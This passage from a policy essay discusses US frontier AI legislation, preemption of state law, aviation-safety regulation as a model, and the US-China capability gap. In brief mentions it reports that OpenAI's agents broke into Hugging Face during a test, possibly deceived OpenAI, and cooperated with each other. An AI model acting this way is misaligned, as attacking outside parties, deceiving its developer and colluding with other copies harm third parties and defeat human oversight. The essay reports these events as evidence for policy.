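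Lieu hoped to pass his bill before the old Congress ended on 3 January 2027, when every unfinished bill lapses. But Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), for *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them. Lieu was about to join the House leadership, and Democrats would control the new Congress. But Democrats would still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto what they passed.

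### Who gets to make the rules

Much of the disagreement in Congress is about preemption, which means replacing state law with federal law. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states keep or add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. For example, an early draft of the FRONTIER Act gave developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York gives them 72 hours. New York could keep its shorter deadline if the federal one were a floor, but under a ceiling, developers there would have 15 days.

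Supporters of preemption have tried several times to block state AI laws. In 2025 Cruz led an effort to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House plan that followed in March asked Congress to override burdensome state laws and opposed a new federal body with power to write AI rules (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026).

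The administration also pressured states directly. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia wrote HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It also would have required child-protection plans for popular chatbots. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't end his career, though voters may have had other reasons to choose him.

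Trahan and Obernolte's June 2026 draft proposed a narrower ban, a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI. States could still have regulated its use. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze. Labour unions, safety groups and some conservatives also objected. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

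In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal safety framework yet, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. The July bill narrowed preemption again, to rules on disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. It still barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in those areas. A court would have to decide whether the word "new" protects laws already on the books, though the sponsors' summary makes clear that they meant to displace SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

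After the election, Trahan changed her position and on 19 November published an outline that would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not accepted the change by the end of the month, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might proceed without him.

### The industry's case and the states' reply

Developers train one model and sell it everywhere, so they would rather follow one law than fifty. Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who also supported it, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). The White House says AI development is "an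 inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects national security (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). There is also a democratic argument for a single national law, because when California regulates a model that the whole country uses, people in Ohio live with rules they had no part in choosing.

States respond that they act because Congress does not. Brad Carson of Public First, who also runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says states have protected families from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled.

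The patchwork of state laws is also less of a problem for frontier models than the industry suggests. New York amended its law to match California's $500 million revenue threshold and its fine for a first violation, and Fiefia's Utah bill used the same threshold. Where two reporting deadlines differ, a developer that meets the shorter one complies with both. States could diverge more in future, and laws on chatbots, hiring or medical AI already vary more, but neither the July bill nor Trahan's November outline would end that.

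Preemption can also happen within a state. California's SB 53 bans local regulation of frontier models, so a Californian city could not regulate them as Cambridge regulated gene research in 1977.

A ceiling might still be a good trade for people worried about catastrophes. States would lose some small fines, but the country would gain compulsory audits and a way to halt a dangerous model. State attorneys general could enforce many of the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. But only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order, and if the Secretary never did, a ceiling would prevent states from strengthening their own audit and reporting rules in response. A floor avoids that risk, and it would add little to developers' burden as long as states keep copying one another's rules. Its main disadvantage is that some Republicans may support a federal law only if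 it overrides state laws.

### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no developer was publicly known to have paid a fine under any of these frontier laws. This is weak evidence about whether the laws work, since most had barely begun. The European Commission had been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models for only four months, and New York's law had not taken effect.

California's SB 53 had been in force for 11 months. In February the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had caught xAI missing a deadline, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied it, and no state lawsuit became public. The dispute was largely over what the framework's wording meant, a predictable problem when companies write the rules that bind them.

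Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well California uses its law. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records act. ZwillGen says annual summaries start in January 2027, but they will be anonymised and combined, so readers may not learn which company reported what.

SB 53 may not have required a report on the Hugging Face attack. It counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A report might still have been due if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for loss of control, so officials would be much more likely to hear about near misses.

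SB 53 may have made developers somewhat more careful in ways nobody can observe. But the leading companies had published safety frameworks before the law required them, so the existence of those frameworks is weak evidence of the law's effect.

### Is law too slow?

Congress passed steamboat safety laws in 1838, 1852 and 1871. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a study of early industrial regulation, treats this series of laws as an example of rules failing to prevent the harm they targeted. AI is changing much faster than steam boilers did. The study's main example is SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

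SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. As chips improve, the same computing gets cheaper. One research group had projected that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029. Models as powerful as those the bill covered would therefore have fallen below the cost threshold.

The AI Kill Switch Act repeats the mistake by covering only systems that cost more than $100 million to train at cloud prices. The FRONTIER Act has a related flaw because it lets officials raise its thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

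The FRONTIER Act's audits would also arrive late. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to hire an auditor within a year of the first one being licensed. If Trump signed the bill early in 2027, some developers might not have an auditor until the second half of 2028. The power to issue emergency orders has no such waiting period. Lawmakers can partly answer the criticism that regulation is slow by granting emergency powers immediately and leaving technical details to officials, who can revise rules faster than Congress can change a statute. The proposal to test models before release, as regulators do with aircraft, would go further by making developers wait for officials.

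### Does it favour large firms?

Critics of SB 1047 warned that its compliance costs would strengthen the biggest developers. The later laws mostly avoid this by putting their main duties on large companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a small developer that trained a frontier model would have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents, but only the largest companies would need a permanent auditor.

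A more serious danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would hire its own auditor, as Anthropic did with Accenture. The bill tries to keep auditors independent through conflict-of-interest rules and annual reports to Congress. An auditor could also lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to be unsafe. But even an incompetent auditor would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proved wilful misconduct.

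### Does it fix on the wrong risks?

Newsom's veto message argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones SB 1047 covered. Nathan Calvin, who advised on the bill, replied that no regulation could really reach such models. If he is right, the large ones are still worth regulating, because their developers are few and easy to find. The AI researcher Andrew Ng objected more broadly that the law should punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate how companies build models. That works for fraud, where a person misuses a tool, but it doesn't help much when the developer's own agents attack someone during a test.

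Other critics think the emphasis on catastrophe neglects more ordinary harms. The threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion would exclude most of what worries parents, workers and the neighbours of data centres. Legislators can deal with those problems in separate laws, and the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

The bill's safety standard is harder to defend because auditors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its next model to cure diseases could use that test to justify a very large risk, and the auditor would have no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk. Regulators of other dangerous technologies have often set a limit on the risk, which an engineer can at least try to check.

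## How aviation regulation worked and where it failed

Aviation regulators set a numerical limit on risk, requiring engineers to show that any failure that would destroy an airliner is likely to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. American regulators took more than fifty years to reach that number, and they started because the aviation industry had asked for regulation.

### Why airlines wanted rules

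In the early 1920s, anyone in the United States could buy a surplus military aircraft and sell rides in it. TIME's *Aeronautics Dangerous Gypsies* gives a trade association's figures for 1922. Established companies flew half of the country's 1,200 civilian aircraft and had 12 accidents, which injured seven people. Itinerant pilots had 122 accidents, which injured 100. The association wanted its members to look good, and its figures don't account for how many hours each group flew, but these two problems are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. In 1923, accidents at travelling air shows killed 85 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

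This hurt respectable companies because the public could not easily tell good operators from bad ones. Key.Aero's *The competition that tried to make flying safer* describes how crashes and press reports about them reduced demand for early passenger services.

Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* models what an airline spends to prevent crashes and what it loses when they happen. If S is the probability that a flight lands safely, e(S) is the cost of achieving that probability, and D is the airline's loss from a crash, then the average combined cost per flight is e(S) + (1 − S)D. This cost is lowest when a little more prevention would cost as much as the crash losses it avoids.

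D leaves out what other airlines lose when a crash makes their passengers stay at home. Suppose a crash costs the airline $100 million and its competitors another $50 million. If preventing the crash costs $120 million, no airline has a financial reason to prevent it, although the industry as a whole would gain $30 million. A rule that binds every airline solves this problem.

Airlines also wanted a federal law because they lacked insurance, airports and navigation lights, as the archivist Charles Downs explains in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*. Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, called aviation "the only industry that favors" its own regulation, though Downs thinks this was not quite accurate. The act made Hoover's department responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. It also gave airlines public money by having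 the department build beacons and promote the industry.

William MacCracken, a lawyer who had drafted much of the law, became the first regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration's history *William P. MacCracken, Jr* recounts that in 1930, after he had left the post, he chaired meetings where the postmaster general and the large airlines discussed new airmail routes. Three companies got most of the contracts, and smaller operators complained of favouritism.

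### Whether AI companies share that interest

A crash can also help an airline's competitors by sending them its customers. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) found evidence of this in the share prices of airlines that had not crashed, along with evidence that some of the damage spread to the rest of the industry. *Assessing fear of flying after a plane crash* (Castillo-Manzano, Pedregal and Pozo-Barajas, 2012) found that the airline involved in a crash in Madrid lost 20% of its traffic in the long term. *After the Crash*, by contrast, found no detectable reluctance to fly on the DC-10 less than a year after one crashed in Chicago in 1979 and killed 273 people.

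AI companies probably have a weaker shared interest in preventing one another's accidents than airlines did. Passengers fear crashes because they could be on board. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company, and ChatGPT's users had little reason to feel less safe. AI developers also compete on safety, so they may gain from a rival's accident. By contrast, Savage notes that airlines hardly ever mention their rivals' safety records.

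The companies all fear how politicians might respond to a disaster. This gives them a reason to want some regulation, but not necessarily the kind that would prevent the disaster.

### The Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956, two airliners left Los Angeles three minutes apart and collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Air traffic controllers were not responsible for keeping them apart in that airspace, so the pilots had to see and avoid each other.

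The collision clearly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. Congress funded radar and controllers, and in 1957 a presidential adviser, Edward Curtis, recommended a single agency to manage the airspace. But Congress did not create the agency until two more collisions, each between an airliner and a military jet, killed 61 people in April and May 1958. President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August, three months after the May collision.

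The act put one civilian agency, now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in charge of safety rules and of airspace that civilian and military aircraft shared. Public alarm got the law passed, but officials had already worked out what it should do. Airlines also wanted the new system, which would let them fly more aircraft safely.

### What made flying safer

**Certification.** A manufacturer needs a certificate for a new design, another for its production system, and one for each aircraft it builds. Even a test flight needs an experimental certificate.

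Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit from past accident rates. Airliners had a serious accident about once in a million hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, or one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of that risk. Engineers can meet the limit by duplicating parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

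Certification cannot catch a danger that nobody has thought of. The British Comet, the first jet airliner, had already been certified when two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate flights, and found that the metal cracked from fatigue far sooner than the designers had expected.

**Independent investigation.** The 1926 act made one department responsible for both navigation aids and investigating crashes those aids might have caused. When a crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935, the department mostly blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department. Congress tried several arrangements before making the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent in 1975. The board cannot make rules, but the government has to reply to its recommendations within 90 days.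 The board also doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate, whereas METR needed one from OpenAI.

**Confidential reports.** In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

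The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over in 1976. Its analysts remove names from each report, add it to a public database and send out warnings. The FAA usually doesn't penalise a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, though it makes exceptions for crimes and accidents. The system has received more than two million reports. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) suggests a similar database for AI.

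**Joint safety work.** After two major crashes in 1996, a presidential commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied past accidents, ranked possible fixes by how many deaths they would prevent, and agreed on which to adopt. By 2008 the team reported an 83% reduction in the risk of death on US airlines. In *The Regulator as an Industry Ally*, Murphy, an airline pilot, argues that no regulation could have forced companies to share information on this scale. But their willingness to share can't be assumed, since Datamation's *Air travel safety has come a long way* notes that airlines had held data back for fear of competitors and lawsuits.

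### Which gains came from which part

The long decline in airline deaths is easier to show than to explain. These worldwide figures come from Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, who study aviation risk:

| Period | Passenger deaths |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 per 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 1 per 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 per 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 per 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 per 7.9 million |
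| 2018–2022 | 1 per 13.7 million |

An even steeper fall came earlier, when the fatal accident rate for US jets dropped from about 40 per million departures in 1959 to fewer than two a decade later. Better engines and more experience with jets probably explain much of that drop, but nobody has separated their effect from that of certification.

Rules that followed a particular investigation have the clearest results. After the 1974 crash near Washington, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground, and such crashes became much rarer. A collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986, and Congress then required equipment that gives pilots instructions for avoiding other aircraft. After installing it, US airlines had no fatal mid-air collision until January 2025.

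The effect of the confidential reports is harder to measure, because nobody can count the crashes they prevented. The 83% fall credited to the joint team overstates its effect, since the count started from an unusually bad period and other improvements were under way. It was still a large fall in an industry that had already dealt with the obvious dangers.

In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins urges AI companies to learn from this record. He put the risk of dying on a US airline over the previous five years at almost zero. But in January 2025 an army helicopter had hit an airliner approaching Washington, killing 67 people. The collision happened too low for the airliner's equipment to give avoidance instructions. Records showed that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near that airport more than 15,000 times since October 2021. The FAA had this data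 but had not moved the helicopter route.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus began offering its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft, but in July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbuses. Within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. It wanted 737 pilots to be able to fly the new version without simulator training. If regulators required that training, Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft.

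The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. Several decisions made the software dangerous:

1. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two.
2. Boeing rated accidental activation in normal flight as "major", well below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would correct it within seconds. That rating made a single sensor acceptable.
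3. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, and some of the FAA engineers who needed to know did not find out.
4. Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA calculated that the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, the same failure caused a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157 people.

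China grounded the aircraft the next day. The European Union and many other countries followed on 12 March. The FAA had the legal power to ground it too, but said it had no basis for doing so. The United States grounded it on 13 March, after Canada.

### Delegation and capture

The FAA has long delegated some of its checks to manufacturers' employees. Without delegation it would need thousands more engineers, and few people outside Boeing know a Boeing design as well as the company does. From 2009 Boeing itself chose and managed the employees who did these checks. It had about 1,500 of them, overseen by an FAA office with a few dozen staff.

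Delegation makes regulatory capture easier because the regulator depends on the company for information, though American flying became extremely safe while the FAA was delegating a great deal of work. Of the Boeing employees who did delegated work and answered a 2016 company survey, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure. The House transportation committee, which published the survey in its 2020 report on the MAX, also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on two other safety questions. Congress passed a law giving manufacturers more delegated authority, at the industry's urging, and the president signed it 24 days before the Lion Air crash.

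This happened even though Congress had formally separated promotion from safety in 1996 by removing the FAA's duty to promote aviation. It had split the Atomic Energy Commission in much the same way two decades earlier.

Capture may not be the whole explanation. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines and families. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged. A company can also deceive a regulator it hasn't captured, but this would be harder if the regulator did more of the testing itself.

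In December 2020, Congress passed a reform law that requires the FAA to approve the employees a manufacturer chooses for delegated work and penalizes managers who pressure them. Manufacturers must also disclose details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The law dealt mainly with design, and Boeing's next serious failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX over Oregon because workers had not refitted its bolts. The FAA responded by capping Boeing's production, which cost the company far more than most fines would have.

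### Amodei's proposal

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating frontier AI much as the FAA regulates aviation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that models should be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If a model failed, its release should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". A government agency could do the testing, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

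The rules proposed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, but the evaluator in that plan could not block a model, according to the Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

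The private testers would be more independent than the people who checked the MAX, at least on paper.

| | Boeing's delegated employees | Evaluators under Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Boeing | An outside organisation with no financial interest in the developer |
| Who selects them | Boeing | The developer, though an agency could assign them at random in high-stakes cases |
| Who pays | Boeing | Undecided, with government money or an industry fund as options |
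| What they apply | Detailed federal standards | Their own judgement, until standards exist |
| Who can overrule them | The FAA | A government agency, within limits |

To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests that the agency might be allowed to act only on specific violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. If a properly qualified evaluator with enough access judged a model safe, the agency would have to accept that judgement. This could be a serious weakness, because an FAA under the same limits could not have grounded the 737 MAX on its own judgement.

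But the fear of abuse is reasonable. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that officials who restrict a model should publish their reasons and allow an appeal, and criticises the White House for doing neither. The agency could keep the power to act on its own judgement and still have to defend each decision in court.

Amodei's tests would also come later than the FAA's first controls. An aircraft needs a certificate before its first test flight, but Anthropic's framework does not require a permit to train a model or test it internally. Developers would report on the risks of internal use.

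### Testing without a standard

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with aircraft is that nobody has an AI equivalent of one failure in a billion hours. Anthropic would let officials act against a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", but two evaluators could disagree about whether a given model posed one. The method behind the aviation number may not work for AI either, because it relies on parts failing independently. A second copy of an AI model is a poor check on the first because both may make the same mistake, or they may cooperate, as the agents did in July.

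The FAA itself has this difficulty. CSET's *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* examined how the agency could handle AI in aircraft and found too few expert staff and too few standards for testing AI systems.

Supporters can reply that aviation began without such standards. MacCracken issued his first rules in 1926, decades before anyone calculated failure rates, and regulators improved them after each crash. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that AI developers borrow from aviation and nuclear power and set measurable thresholds now. But many people died while aviation regulators were learning from crashes. Amodei himself expects that the most powerful AI systems may eventually threaten humanity, and regulators cannot learn by trial and error from an accident on that scale.

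### Keeping up with new models

The MAX took about five years to certify, although it was only a new version of an old aircraft. A frontier model may be out of date within months. Testers who took even six months would either delay every release, which some campaigners would welcome, or approve models that developers had already replaced.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers rather than particular models, which would avoid some of this. Aviation regulation covers both companies and products, since an airline needs an operating certificate as well as certified aircraft. Inspectors based at a developer could watch how it trained and used models between releases, and could test new models faster because they would already know its systems. But they would also be more likely to adopt the company's point of view.

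### Whether the rules protect established firms

Anthropic had a commercial interest in its timing. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that the company had filed draft papers for a share sale that month and released a new model the same week. RAND raises the common objection that overly strict security requirements could create barriers for small firms.

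Aviation offers some support for the charge that regulation protects established companies from competition. From 1938, a federal board decided which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start major new airlines and approved none. But that power was separate from the safety rules. Congress began removing the controls on fares and routes in 1978, new airlines entered the market, and flying continued to get safer. Regulators can therefore demand high standards without deciding how many companies may compete.

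Anthropic's thresholds would exempt small developers, but the greater danger is that large ones would write the tests. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, wants the industry to write binding safety rules under government supervision, as stockbrokers do in the United States. That would bring in expertise that officials lack, but the supervisors would depend on the companies much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

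Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government do the testing first and hand it over to approved private bodies only as a healthy market for them develops. Officials would keep the authority to step in. They would also be harder to mislead when judging others' tests because they would already have learned how to test a model themselves.

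## What happens when a constraint stops at the border

A Chinese AI developer can publish a model's weights without American approval, whereas a foreign airline needs that approval to land in New York. If American law slowed only American developers, a country that had not slowed down could soon have the most capable AI, and the world might be no safer. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

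Dario Amodei accepts a version of this objection. In a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond that point Chinese projects will pull ahead.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a leader is four months ahead, meaning its rival's best model matches what the leader had four months ago. The leader then halves its pace, while the rival still makes a month's progress each month. The gap shrinks by half a month monthly, so the rival catches up in eight months.

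If the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction r of its old pace, the rival catches up after L/(1 − r) months. But a rival that partly copies the leader will slow down too. If a share c of its progress comes from copying, catching up takes L/((1 − c)(1 − r)) months.

| Lead | Leader's new pace | Months until the rival catches up, without copying | The same, if half its progress is copied |
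|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Three-quarters | 16 | 32 |
| 4 months | Half | 8 | 16 |
| 4 months | Full stop | 4 | 8 |
| 7 months | Half | 14 | 28 |
| 7 months | Full stop | 7 | 14 |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't give the leader more time for safety work. With a four-month lead and no copying, the leader can give up four months of progress, whether it stops for four months or runs at half pace for eight. Amodei wants an extra year or two. With a seven-month lead, one year would require a copying share of about 42%, and two years about 71%.

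ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. On a loose reading, about half of Chinese progress comes from copying. The United States could then lose about 14 months before Chinese developers caught up, which is enough for Amodei's one year but not for two.

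Copying includes reading published research, stealing secrets and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation.

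The formula leaves out some important possibilities. A thief who took the leader's weights would end the lead immediately. A rival that automated its own research first could progress faster than its previous full speed. However, ChinaTalk points out that each step in capability takes several times more computing power, so giving up some of that power slows a developer less than one might expect. If a developer had been quadrupling its training computation every year, halving that computation would set it back by six months.

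Holding back finished models has a different effect from slowing research. If American companies tested each model for six more months before release, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to copy it. The public might see the gap between released models narrow while the Americans' true lead stayed about the same.

### What the estimates of the gap measure

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), uses its own tests. The Decoder reports an estimate of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, and The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares scores.

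| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, whatever their country | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| UK institute, in The Decoder | Open-weight and leading models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
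| Stanford, in The Next Web | Scores of the best American and Chinese models | 2.7% |

The four-month figure is for open-weight models. Many of the best of these are Chinese, but the figure is not an estimate of China's position. Stanford's 2.7% is a difference in scores, not time, so it can't be used in the formula.

Single releases can also give a false impression. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 ranked third that month on one widely used index, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September. In late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the index and the best American one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, though the index had changed its methods in the meantime.

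All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. The models that were speeding up Anthropic's research in the autumn were unreleased, so the real American lead may be longer than the published estimates. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that policymakers should ask how big the gap would be if the United States slowed down. The answer depends on how much Chinese developers can do with their own chips, researchers and data.

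A bigger lead might not settle the argument. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, the objection rules out every slowdown, and measuring the lead could not answer it. Politicians who raise this objection should have to say how large a lead would be enough.

The objection also assumes that China is racing for the same thing. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, rather than to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. But DeepSeek's founder has said that his company is trying to build it, so Chinese companies may not follow Beijing's priorities.

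### Using access to a market

A government can influence foreign companies that want to sell in its market. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the European version the Brussels effect. A company has to follow EU rules in Europe, and it will follow them everywhere if making separate versions costs more than it saves. In her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford argues that this happens when a market is large, its regulators are capable, their rules are strict, the people those rules protect cannot easily move elsewhere, and the product is hard to split into regional versions.

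It is hard to train a model separately for each region, and once a developer has tested a model and secured its weights for Europe, it has done so for everyone. But the developer can easily leave Europe out when it releases the model.

In March 2023 Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later with new privacy controls. OpenAI gave users worldwide one of these controls, an option to keep their conversations out of training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act. But Meta refused to sign it, and its licence for the Llama 4 models did not allow companies based in the EU to use them directly.

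DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that European law did not apply to it. Italy blocked its chatbot in January 2025, but anyone in the country could still download the model's weights. The Brussels effect therefore works best on companies that depend on European revenue, which at the frontier are mostly American. It could make those companies more careful without doing much to slow rivals like DeepSeek.

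### Withholding chips

Export controls don't need the other country's consent. Since December 2025 the United States has let Nvidia sell its second-tier chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers but none had shipped, and that Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the H200 was still the best chip China could license in November and Chinese companies had ordered few.

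Chinese companies could also rent computing power from chips they were not allowed to buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries filled up with restricted chips and supplied computing power to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that file monthly reports.

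The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is tiny compared with a frontier data centre, but enough for some serious work. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on a version of the H100 made for China, which 750 chips could supply in about five months. It then built R1, the model that shook stock markets in January 2025, on top of V3.

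The rule may not survive in court. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had previously advised that renting out computing power was outside its export rules, and had asked Congress for a law on the subject.

Even so, Tom's Hardware cites reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu delayed releases because it lacked chips, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine months. Under the formula, a gap of nine months instead of seven would give the leader two more months to spend, or four if half the rival's progress is copied.

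Controls also encourage China to make its own chips. DeepSeek is already moving to Huawei's chips. Trump made this point on 20 November, when he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" but could accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent thinks Chinese chips are many years behind. If he is right, controls could protect a slowdown of a year or two, the period that matters most for Amodei's plan.

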